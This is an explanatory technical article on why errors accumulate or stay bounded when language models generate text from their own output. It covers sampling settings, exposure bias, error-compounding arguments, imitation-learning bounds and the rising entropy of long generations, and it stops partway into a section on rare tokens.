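# Stability of autoregressive rollouts and repeated generation in language models

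## Running a language model on its own output

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or other small piece of text. To generate longer text, software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. This procedure is called *autoregressive* because each output becomes part of the next input. From the second step on, the input includes some of the model's own output, and after a few thousand steps it may contain little else. The resulting sequence is a *rollout*, and its length in tokens or steps is its *horizon*.

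No language model predicts perfectly, so a model run on its own output has its own errors in its input. These errors may fade, persist or multiply as the rollout gets longer, and research on stability examines which of these happens and when. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from confusing the several meanings of "stable".

### From scores to text

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words such as "ing". A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. The *context* is all the text the model reads when it predicts the next token, including whatever it has generated so far. The network computes a score called a *logit*, which can be any real number, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

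In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example with the vocabulary reduced to four words. The context is "So long and thanks for", and the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax gives the probabilities in the temperature 1 row below.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Words that a top-p cut of 0.9 keeps |
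|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | all |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | all, the |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | all, the, your |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | all four |

*Sampling* means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. *Temperature* is the number the software divides every logit by before the softmax. Lowering it makes the most likely token more probable, and raising it flattens the distribution. The effect depends only on differences between logits. "All" has a logit 0.3 higher than "the" (this difference is its *logit gap*), so the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is e^(0.3/T), which is about 1.35 at temperature 1 and about 20 at temperature 0.1. In the limit of temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

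Greedy decoding tends to give generic, repetitive text, while sampling from the full distribution tends to give incoherent text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) traced the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens. Each is improbable, but their combined probability is high enough that a sampler regularly picks one. Their remedy was *top-p sampling*, or nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws from the set. With p = 0.9 at temperature 1, "that" drops out and the other three words get probabilities of roughly 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The size of the set depends on the shape of the distribution, and Holtzman and colleagues found that in real text it usually ranges from one token to about a thousand.

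### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

During training, the model gets a passage of real text and assigns probabilities to the next token at each position, without choosing one. Its penalty at each position is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the passage continues with "all", and about 1.90 if it continues with "your". The training procedure adjusts the network to lower the average loss. It always moves on to the next position of the real passage, whatever the model predicted, which is called *teacher forcing*.

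In training, the context after "So long and thanks for" is "So long and thanks for all", because that is what the passage contains. In use, a sampler at temperature 1 picks "the" a third of the time, and the model has to continue from "So long and thanks for the". One such substitution is harmless, but over hundreds of tokens the substitutions can carry the context away from anything in the training data. *Exposure bias* is this mismatch between the real text a model reads in training and the self-written text it reads in use. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare it to a self-driving car that learned by imitating a human driver and slowly drifts off the road.

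*Generalization in Generation* (2019) distinguishes teacher forcing from exposure bias, although people often use the terms interchangeably. It treats teacher forcing as a possible cause and exposure bias as the symptom. Teacher forcing makes generated text differ from real text only in combination with errors in the model. A model that had learned the exact probability of every next token after every possible context would also give the exact probability of any whole text, which is the product of those next-token probabilities. Sampling from it at temperature 1 would therefore produce text with the same distribution as real text, even though the model never saw its own output in training. The sampling settings are a separate source of mismatch, since even this perfect model would depart from human text at temperature 0.5.

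Researchers have disputed for years how much exposure bias harms real models. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questions whether it is a serious problem for teacher-forced training, noting that this training remained the dominant method despite the criticism. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) argues that it is, using an analysis from imitation learning and evidence that errors accumulate. The answer depends partly on error bounds, which in turn depend on assumptions about the model.

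### Three feedback loops

A model's output can be fed back to it in more than one way. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) splits any such loop into the model, which generates an output from the current context, and an update rule, which builds the next context from the old one and the output. Three kinds of loop are relevant here.

In the *token loop*, the model outputs a single token and the rule appends it to the context. A language model generates every answer by running this loop.

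In the *rewriting loop*, the model's output is a whole text that replaces the previous one. For example, a model paraphrases a paragraph, then paraphrases the paraphrase, and so on. In the experiments of *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), open and commercial models did this to human-written texts for 15 rounds. The wording settled into an alternation, with each paraphrase resembling the one from two rounds earlier.

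In the *conversation loop*, the model reads a transcript before each new reply. The transcript includes the model's earlier replies and labels each speaker. The other speaker may be a person or a model.

The last two loops contain the token loop, since the model still generates each paraphrase or reply token by token. They differ in what they keep from one round to the next. Rewriting keeps only the latest text, so any mistake or fact that a paraphrase drops is lost, whereas a transcript retains both. Software often limits how much of the transcript is kept. In one of Kaplanski's set-ups, the loop retained only the last 12,000 characters, and text that he inserted in the middle of a run was cut within 10 to 15 further steps. He concludes that stability is a property of the model and the update rule together, so a result about one kind of loop may not hold for another.

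### Fixed points, cycles and chaos

Much of the vocabulary for such loops comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A dynamical system has a *state* and a rule that turns the current state into the next one. The logistic map, a classic model of insect populations, is about the simplest example with interesting behaviour. Its state is one number x, and its rule is

next x = r · x · (1 − x),

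where r is a constant.

With r = 2.5 and a starting value of 0.1, the next values are 0.225, 0.436, 0.615, 0.592 and 0.604, and the sequence converges to 0.6. This value is a *fixed point*, meaning that a system in that state stays there, since 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. Nearby values converge to it because each step multiplies a small deviation by −0.5, so the next value is on the other side of 0.6 and half as far away. Zero is also a fixed point, but small deviations from it grow by a factor of 2.5 per step, so in practice the sequence doesn't stay near it.

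An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, that the process moves towards and then stays in. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its *basin*. Here the basin of 0.6 is every number strictly between 0 and 1. If the process starts at 1.1, it goes to −0.275, then to −0.877, and continues to decrease without bound.

With r = 3.2, the sequence eventually alternates between 0.513 and 0.799. This is a *limit cycle* of period two, the same pattern as the alternating paraphrases.

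With r = 4, the logistic map neither settles nor repeats. Two runs that start at 0.3 and 0.3001 reach 0.554 and 0.147 after twelve steps, because the gap between them roughly doubles at each step. This *sensitivity to small changes* is the central feature of chaos. The *Lyapunov exponent* measures it as the average logarithm of the growth factor per step. The exponent is ln 2, about 0.69, for r = 4, and about −0.69 for r = 2.5, where differences halve. Despite this chaos, both runs at r = 4 stay between 0 and 1 forever, and almost any pair of runs will spend the same share of their time in each part of that interval.

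The token loop fits this vocabulary badly in one respect, because its state is the entire context, which grows by a token at every step. Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the process can therefore never return to an earlier state. A text that repeats one sentence forever looks like a limit cycle, but the context is longer after ten repetitions than after nine, and the model may assign different probabilities to what comes next. Claims about loops and attractors in generated text therefore apply only to the most recent tokens. The rewriting loop fits better because it replaces its state, so the same text can recur exactly. A loop that discards old text also fits better once the repetition has filled the context it keeps.

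The terms apply even more loosely under random sampling. At temperatures above zero, the rule gives probabilities for the next state, so a text may leave a pattern that it would never leave under greedy decoding. Kaplanski therefore uses the term "attractor-like" regimes. He represents outputs as embeddings, clusters them, and applies the label only to behaviour that passes at least three of four tests fixed in advance, including whether runs recur or linger in a cluster more than chance would predict. Passing these tests shows a regularity in the outputs but does not prove that the network contains an attractor in the mathematical sense.

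### What "stable" can mean

A rollout has *statistical stability* if its text stays like human text as it gets longer. The comparison may use vocabulary, the amount of repetition, or the probability the model assigns to the text. A rollout can drift from human text by becoming too probable or too improbable, so higher probability is not better. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and scored them with the same model. Methods that search for the most likely continuation produced text that was more probable than human writing, while sampling from the full distribution produced text that was less probable.

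*Dynamical stability* concerns whether small differences grow. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs should have been identical, but they produced 80 different texts. The differences began as rounding errors. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server changes the order depending on how many requests it is processing at once. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Most of the variety arose later, since those 8 runs can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts. When the team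 fixed the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

Tokens thus act as a threshold. A tiny change in the logits has no effect on a greedy rollout's text until two candidate tokens are nearly tied, and then it changes all the context that follows. *Chaos in reason* (2026) applies tests for chaos both to the text and to the *hidden states*, the vectors that the network computes for each token, where differences can exist before any word changes. With random sampling, two runs diverge even without a disturbance. Kaplanski found that pairs of undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time in his main setting, so a disturbance counts as having an effect only if it raises the rate above that figure.

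A rollout has *task stability* if the work stays correct, for example if a proof is still valid at line 200 or a program still meets its specification after the fortieth edit.

Statistical stability guarantees task stability only if it is defined strictly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the probabilities a model gives to entire texts are close enough to those of a source that does the task well, the model's average quality on any bounded score must be close to the source's. Matching a few surface statistics does not guarantee this, and neither does insensitivity to small changes.

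In a perfect repetition loop, the three can give different results. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes using beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation as a whole. The text soon began to repeat the name of Mexico's national university endlessly. Such a loop can be very stable dynamically, because each repetition makes the next more probable and a slight change to the logits does not change which token is chosen. It fails statistically because people do not write that way, and it fails at the task because the news story has stopped. If the user had asked for the name a hundred times, however, the same tokens would have been a correct answer up to the hundredth repetition.

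The Feynman runs, by contrast, were dynamically unstable, yet both versions were true at the point where they split, since Queens is part of New York City. In a third combination, a model states something false early in an answer and builds on it consistently in fluent, ordinary prose. This is harder to notice because neither a comparison with human text nor a test of sensitivity would reveal the error.

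## When small errors compound and when they do not

The best-known argument that errors compound is a one-line calculation by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. He set it out in posts in 2023, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Let e be the probability that a newly generated token "exits the tree" of correct answers, so that no continuation can make the answer right. If e is the same at every token and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

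(1 − e)^n.

If each token independently has a probability e = 0.01 of being an error, the probability of generating text with no errors is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that better training can lower e but cannot stop this probability from decaying with length, and that the solution would be a model that does not generate text autoregressively.

### Horizon length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, read the same calculation more optimistically. They write p for the accuracy of a single step, so a model completes t steps without error with probability p^t. The *horizon length* is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate s. Setting p^t = s and taking logarithms gives t · ln(p) = ln(s), so

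horizon length = ln(s) / ln(p).

At a 50% success rate, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon length of about 69 steps, and 0.999 gives about 693.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When per-step accuracy is close to 100%, dividing the error rate by ten makes the horizon ten times as long. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. Even so, someone who needs 99% success can rely on the 0.999 model for only 10 steps, as the last column shows.

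The derivation assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues adopted both assumptions for the derivation only, and in their experiments step accuracy fell as a task went on. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

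The probability of getting n steps in a row correct can decay exponentially even when errors are not independent. This probability always equals the product of (1 − h) over those steps, where h, the *hazard*, is the chance of an error at a step given that every earlier step was correct. The probability decays exponentially whenever the hazard stays above some fixed positive value. If the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, the probability declines only as a power of n. If the hazard shrinks as fast as 1/t², the probability levels off above zero.

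In this form, the formula (1 − e)^n does not include feedback, the effect of earlier errors on later ones. Until the first error, the context contains no errors, and the model faces a similar risk at each step. Feedback matters only after the first error, and the formula counts everything after that point as a failure.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing an alternative model in which a run moves between two states, on track and off track. If a run leaves the track with probability 0.01 per step and returns with probability 0.1, it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long it gets. If it could never return, its chance of still being on track after 500 steps would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Which model applies depends partly on what counts as success. Later tokens cannot repair a wrong digit in a password,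 but a language model that writes down a wrong intermediate result may correct it before giving its answer. Miranda is mainly interested in systems with a verifier, such as a proof checker, that rejects bad steps and lets the language model try again.

An error in the context may also make further errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a recurrence in which the failure rate at each step equals a baseline q plus c times the sum of all earlier failure rates, so each rate is (1 + c) times the previous one. With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the failure rate passes 10% by step 50. The paper presents the recurrence as a qualitative picture and does not fit c to data.

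### Unequal tokens and clustered errors

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea of a single error rate. They divide tokens by their long-range dependence. *Key tokens*, such as factual claims, logical operators and references to something mentioned much earlier, depend on distant context. The rest follow mostly from grammar and nearby words. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, then

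P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two groups. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates and that k grows more slowly than n.

The probability that a long text is correct depends heavily on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with the text's length, n. For example, suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has a 1% error rate on key tokens and no errors elsewhere. If 9% of the tokens are key tokens, k is 900 and the whole text is correct with probability 0.01%. If k grows as the square root of n, k is 100 and the probability is 37%. If k stops growing at 50, the probability is 61% at this length and at any greater length.

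The evidence for slow growth is thin, however. The paper cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend substantially on distant context. If that share is constant, the decay is still exponential, but about eleven times slower. The paper also cites majority voting, in which a model solves a problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. This raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. But independent errors would also scatter the wrong answers and leave the right one most common, so the gain is not evidence against LeCun's assumption. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

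In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) restate the error rates as hazards, which removes the need to assume independence. They also concede that reliability remains hard to achieve where the number of difficult decisions grows with task length. Many long proofs and large programs are probably of this kind.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing lists, using about 200,000 prompts of varying length. An exponential curve of the form (1 − r)^n fitted the results poorly. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in *attention*, the mechanism by which the network weighs earlier tokens, add up over the context but change the output only when their total crosses a threshold.

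The resulting formula has two parameters: a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q = 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²)),

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. It stays near 100% for a while, drops quickly and then declines as a power of the length, which in the long run is slower than any exponential. The formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely in one case. A version in which the attention errors add up like independent noise fitted about equally well, so the data do not settle how the errors accumulate.

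Raju and Netrapalli also argue that the errors at different output tokens are correlated. Correlation matters because the same number of errors can be spread across many runs or concentrated in a few. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, 1% of runs contain a wrong token. If the errors occur independently, 37% of runs are free of errors, but if they always occur in the same runs, 99% are.

### The quadratic bound from imitation learning

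Imitation learning trains machines to act by copying an expert. Its simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the learner to predict the expert's next action from recordings of the expert at work. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning in which the actions are tokens and the expert is the source of the training text. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that the learner's own actions affect which situations it meets later. They derived a bound on its loss relative to the expert that grows with the square of the number of steps.

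*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the reasoning. Suppose that the learner earns one point for every step on which it acts as the expert would, errs with probability ε at each step, and is completely lost after its first error. An error at the first of H steps costs H points, an error at the second costs H − 1, and so on. The expected loss is therefore at most

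ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2.

With ε = 0.001, this comes to about 5 points over 100 steps and 20 points over 200 steps. If the learner recovered immediately after each error, it would lose only one point per error, which averages 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 points over 200.

The second factor of H therefore comes from the steps after an error, when the learner, like the drifting self-driving car, is in situations that the expert's recordings do not cover. If one wrong action does little harm once the expert takes over, methods such as DAgger, which collect the expert's actions for situations the learner has reached, can reduce the growth to linear.

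### How log loss can avoid dependence on the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from recordings alone need not suffer in this way. They analysed training with log loss under the assumption that the class of models available to the training procedure, written Π, contains the true source exactly. Let n now stand for the number of training texts and |Π| for the number of models in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model satisfies

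squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon does not appear in this bound.

*Hellinger distance* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Its square is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the square roots of the outcome's two probabilities. The squared distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. The squared distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time is about 0.0101, so the distance is about 0.1006. In the bound above, the outcomes are whole texts.

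The Hellinger distance limits how much quality the model can lose. Suppose a judge scores every text from 0 to 1. A model's average score is the sum, over all texts, of probability times score. The gap between the source's average score and the model's is largest if the judge gives a 1 to each text that the source produces more often than the model does, and a 0 to all others. This largest gap is called the *total variation distance*, and it never exceeds the Hellinger distance. For the two coins, it is 0.1. A model at a Hellinger distance of 0.06 from its source therefore scores at most 0.06 lower on average, whether the judge is looking for valid proofs, working code or pleasant prose.

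The bound does not depend on the horizon because the log losses of the tokens in a text add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. Training therefore selects the model that makes the training texts most probable. If a wrong model's squared distance from the true source is D², the chance that it gives n training texts a higher probability than the source does is at most (1 − D²/2)^n, which is no more than exp(−nD²/2). Adding up this chance over all |Π| models and setting the total equal to δ gives the bound. With a million models, 10,000 texts and δ = 1%, the squared distance is at most 0.0037 and the distance at most about 0.06, whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand.

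A fixed error per token still accumulates. Over 100 tosses, the squared distance between the two coins grows to about 0.8. But longer training texts also contain more tokens to learn from. If the model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do, these extra tokens can reduce the error per token as fast as the longer rollout adds errors. The theorem assumes that rollouts are as long as the training texts, so it gives no guarantee for a rollout ten times longer than any training text.

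Foster and colleagues prove a stronger result for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Until the learner and expert first disagree, they have been in identical situations, so the probability that they disagree anywhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The analysis can therefore move from the expert's situations to the learner's without the factor of H that the older analysis adds. With one point per step, the loss then grows linearly with the horizon. Writers of text, however, are random experts, who may continue the same sentence in different ways. For random experts and one point per step, any algorithm in some cases needs a number of training runs that grows with the square of the horizon. If a whole text gets a single score from 0 to 1, the bound still does not depend on the horizon.

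Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and saw no significant increase in the learner's loss. They also trained small transformers to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. In this task, for a fixed number of training texts, the loss grew with the number of brackets to be written. They attribute the growth to longer strings requiring a more complex expert and hence a larger class Π. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights also rose, though this is only an indirect sign of complexity.

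### When no model in the class is right

No network is likely to reproduce the source of human text exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues study this case, which they call *misspecification*. The fair comparison is then with the best model in the class. Their *approximation factor* is how many times larger the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the source can be than the best model's, given unlimited training data. With log loss, this factor grows at least in proportion to the horizon H, and in the worst case it is unbounded.

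Suppose a source answers every prompt with 1,000 tokens, each of them "a" or "b" with equal probability, and the class contains two models. Model A is exact except on one prompt in a thousand, where it gives both tokens a tenth of their true probability. Model B gives "a" a probability of 0.52 and "b" 0.48 on every prompt. The squared distance from the source is at most 0.002 for A and about 0.36 for B. About a quarter of the source's texts contain more than 510 "a"s, compared with nearly three-quarters of B's.

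Training nevertheless picks B, because A's rare failures add 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2.3, to its average log loss per text, while B's slight bias adds only 0.8. Log loss has no upper limit, so a very low probability in a rare case can outweigh a small error at every token, even though the small errors are the ones that accumulate with length. Foster and colleagues found that log loss avoids this amplification if some model in the class is close to the source by a stricter measure, but A is not, because the measure heavily penalises giving far too little probability to something the source writes.

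Changing the loss function helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective made up of separate scores for each token has an approximation factor that grows at least linearly with H. A possible reason is that such an objective can't detect the clustering of errors described above. It measures a 1% error at each of 100 steps whether the errors all fall in the same 1% of texts or are spread across 63% of them. The proof uses an artificial model class with separate parameters for every position, in which the best model's squared distance from the source is only 2^(−H). It therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how much real language models are affected.

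A constant factor is possible in principle with a statistical method called the *ρ-estimator*, which compares models in pairs by the probabilities they give to whole texts. It converts each ratio of probabilities into a number between −1 and 1, so no single text can count for more than one point. In the example, A would lose about one point per thousand texts because of its failures, and the method would choose A. The training data therefore contain enough information to avoid the amplification. However, the method has to search over pairs of models at once, using products of H ratios, which is computationally impractical for large networks.

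Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant, even for a simplified class of models whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, if a problem called *learning parity with noise* is as hard as cryptographers believe. The task in this problem is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each example pairs a random string with a label for whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some of the labels are wrong. The proof spreads the faint signal in such data over H tokens, so that each token on its own looks almost random.

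This barrier does not rule out a factor such as the square root of H. For a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens. It reduces the factor to about H/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

### Dependence between tokens

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, relates the damage from an error to the kind of text. The *dependency kernel* is a table that records, for each pair of positions, how much one token reveals about the other when the prompt and all the other tokens are known. The kernel is *banded* if only nearby tokens depend on each other and *dense* if dependence extends across the whole text. Majumdar regards code as roughly banded, because most of its constraints are local, and poetry as dense, because rhyme and theme connect distant lines.

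*Drift* is the distance between the text so far and a reference answer, and an answer is acceptable if its drift stays within a tolerance. Majumdar shows that a text of length L is acceptable with probability at most γ(L) · exp(−εL), where ε is the minimum probability, at every step, that the next token alone breaks the tolerance even after a correct beginning. The factor exp(−εL) is the same decay as in LeCun's argument. The factor γ(L) is at most 1 and can lower the bound further to account for earlier drift. As L grows, γ(L) falls at least exponentially with dense dependence and no faster than exponentially with banded dependence.

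The proof does not show that code withstands errors better than poetry, although Majumdar reads the result as a formal statement of that idea. As Majumdar also notes, γ(L) can never fall faster than exponentially, so the banded bound holds for dense text too, and it allows exponential decay in code. The evidence on which texts are banded comes from stretches of 32 tokens, which are too short to show that a function call depends on a definition 200 lines earlier.

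These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Majumdar assumes that errors add up and that later tokens never bring a text back towards the reference, which rules out self-correction. The comparison of the two kernels also assumes that drift adds to the risk at each position in proportion to how much that position depends on earlier errors.

A verifier can limit compounding by resetting the drift. Majumdar considers an ideal verifier that inspects the text at intervals and replaces a faulty prefix with a correct one, so an error does extra damage only until the next inspection. This verifier must never increase the drift and must be able to judge unfinished text. Compilers and type checkers come fairly close to this for code, but nobody can tell from the first half of a poem whether the last line will complete the theme.

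Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, derives an exponential limit for any single chain of reasoning by assuming that each step erases a fixed share of the difference between correct and incorrect runs. If each step preserves 99% of that difference, an initial advantage of 0.9 for the right conclusion falls to 0.1 after about 219 steps. Liao recommends dividing long reasoning into shorter segments and consolidating the results between them. Liao acknowledges that the fixed share is an assumption. It is doubtful for the token loop, because a correct intermediate result remains in the context word for word and the model can read it again a thousand tokens later.

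### The assumptions that decide the outcome

| Assumption | If it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard stays above a fixed value | The share of error-free runs falls exponentially | The share may fall more slowly or level off |
| A run cannot get back on track after an error | The total loss can grow with the square of the horizon | Each error has a limited cost, and the loss can grow linearly |
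| The class has a fixed size and contains the true source, and training texts are as long as the rollouts | Log loss gives a bound on whole-text distance that does not depend on the horizon | The squared distance can exceed the best model's by a factor that grows with the horizon |

The first two assumptions concern a particular model and task, and experiments can test them. The third is harder to check because nobody has the true distribution of human text to compare with, but it has a testable consequence. If a model's rollouts matched human writing, the model would, on average, be no more uncertain at the thousandth token of its own text than at the thousandth token of a person's.

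## Rising entropy in long free generation

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. It is the average of minus the logarithm of each possible token's probability, weighted by that probability. In the earlier four-word example, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, the entropy is 1.21 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Log loss also averages minus the logarithm of the model's probabilities, but over the tokens that people write. If people continued "So long and thanks for" with the four words at these rates, the log loss would also be 1.21. If they wrote "all" 70% of the time, "the" 20%, "your" 7% and "that" 3%, the log loss would be 1.00, and the model would be less certain than it should be.

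A model is *entropy calibrated* if the two quantities match over whole texts:

entropy of the model's own rollouts = log loss on human text.

The model conditions on its own earlier tokens on the left and on human-written tokens on the right, so a gap that widens with each step is a sign that the model's own output is causing it to drift.

Calibration is easy to achieve on its own. A model that always gives every token the same probability is perfectly calibrated, since its entropy and log loss both equal the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but it writes gibberish. A useful model also needs a low log loss.

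### The first measurements

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared the two quantities in two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and two transformers, the type behind current language models. The table gives the results as *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the log loss or entropy. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among roughly 50 equally likely words.

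| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text, at step 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

Each rollout began with real text, and the model then sampled from its full distribution. The team averaged the entropy at each step over more than 500 rollouts. GPT-2's developers had not released its training data, so the team used *New York Times* articles as the human text. GPT-2's entropy rose by about 0.95 nats per token.

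Braverman and colleagues also derived a bound on the gap. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, give it in a short form. If a model's log loss is ε per token above the lowest possible value, its entropy at step t can differ from its log loss by as much as

ε + √(εt).

With ε = 0.01, the bound on the gap is 0.33 nats at step 10, 1.01 at step 100 and 3.17 at step 1,000. It grows because a fixed error per token adds up to an excess loss of εt over the whole text so far. Halving the bound at a given step requires cutting ε to about a quarter.

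The short form leaves out a factor that depends on the vocabulary. In full, the bound on the average gap over a text of T tokens, with a vocabulary of M tokens, is

√(2ε(T + 1)) · (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T).

For ε = 0.01, T = 1,000 and M = 50,000, the bound is about 48 nats. Entropy cannot exceed ln M, or 10.8 nats, so the bound is uninformative here. At this length, it becomes informative only if ε is below about 0.0005.

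An example from the same paper shows that such large gaps are possible. Suppose a model copies the source exactly, except that at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. This flaw raises its loss on human text by only about 0.001 nats per token, because human text never contains the switch. But 63% of the model's own rollouts have switched by step 1,000. If normal text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, the average entropy at that step is about 8 nats.

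### Larger models

Cao and colleagues tested whether the problem disappears in larger models. They measured 19 base models (models trained only to predict text) from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.41 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum and solutions to programming problems. For each dataset, the model started from 5,000 human-written openings of 128 tokens and generated up to 1,024 tokens for each at temperature 1.

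Log loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly from the first token to the last, while entropy in the models' own continuations kept rising. On articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, but on code it rose less in the larger models.

To quantify this, the team fitted the calibration error (average entropy minus average log loss) to a power of model size. An exponent of 0 means size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means the error shrinks faster as models grow.

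| Families | Data | Exponent | Error left in a model ten times larger | Growth in size that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Llama 2 | Text | about 0 | 100% | none is enough |
| Pythia, Llama 2 | Code | about −0.2 | 63% | 32 times |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Text | about −0.13 | 74% | about 200 times |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Code | about −0.35 | 45% | about 7 times |

Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers ended training on cleaner and less varied data. They cannot check this, since only Pythia's training details are public. The team generated text with the full networks but scored it with compressed 4-bit versions, which may slightly inflate the measured entropy.

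In Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations, excerpts with an entropy of 5 to 8 nats per token are incoherent, and the worst is a jumble of symbols and code fragments. Excerpts below 1 nat are repetitive or copied, and include a long list of tropical storms and what appears to be a memorised article about an episode of *The Office*. Excerpts at about 2.5 nats read like an encyclopedia. Normal entropy is a sign of statistical stability, but the facts can still be wrong. For example, one excerpt has a television show start on August 13 and places "the following evening" on August 19.

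### Rare tokens and derailment

Cao and colleagues suggest that scale helps so little because of rare tokens. In most text, the frequency of the i-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. The closer α is to 1, the more of the text rare tokens make up. They measured α at 0.92 for the Wikipedia articles, 1.11 for the stories and 1.5 for the code.

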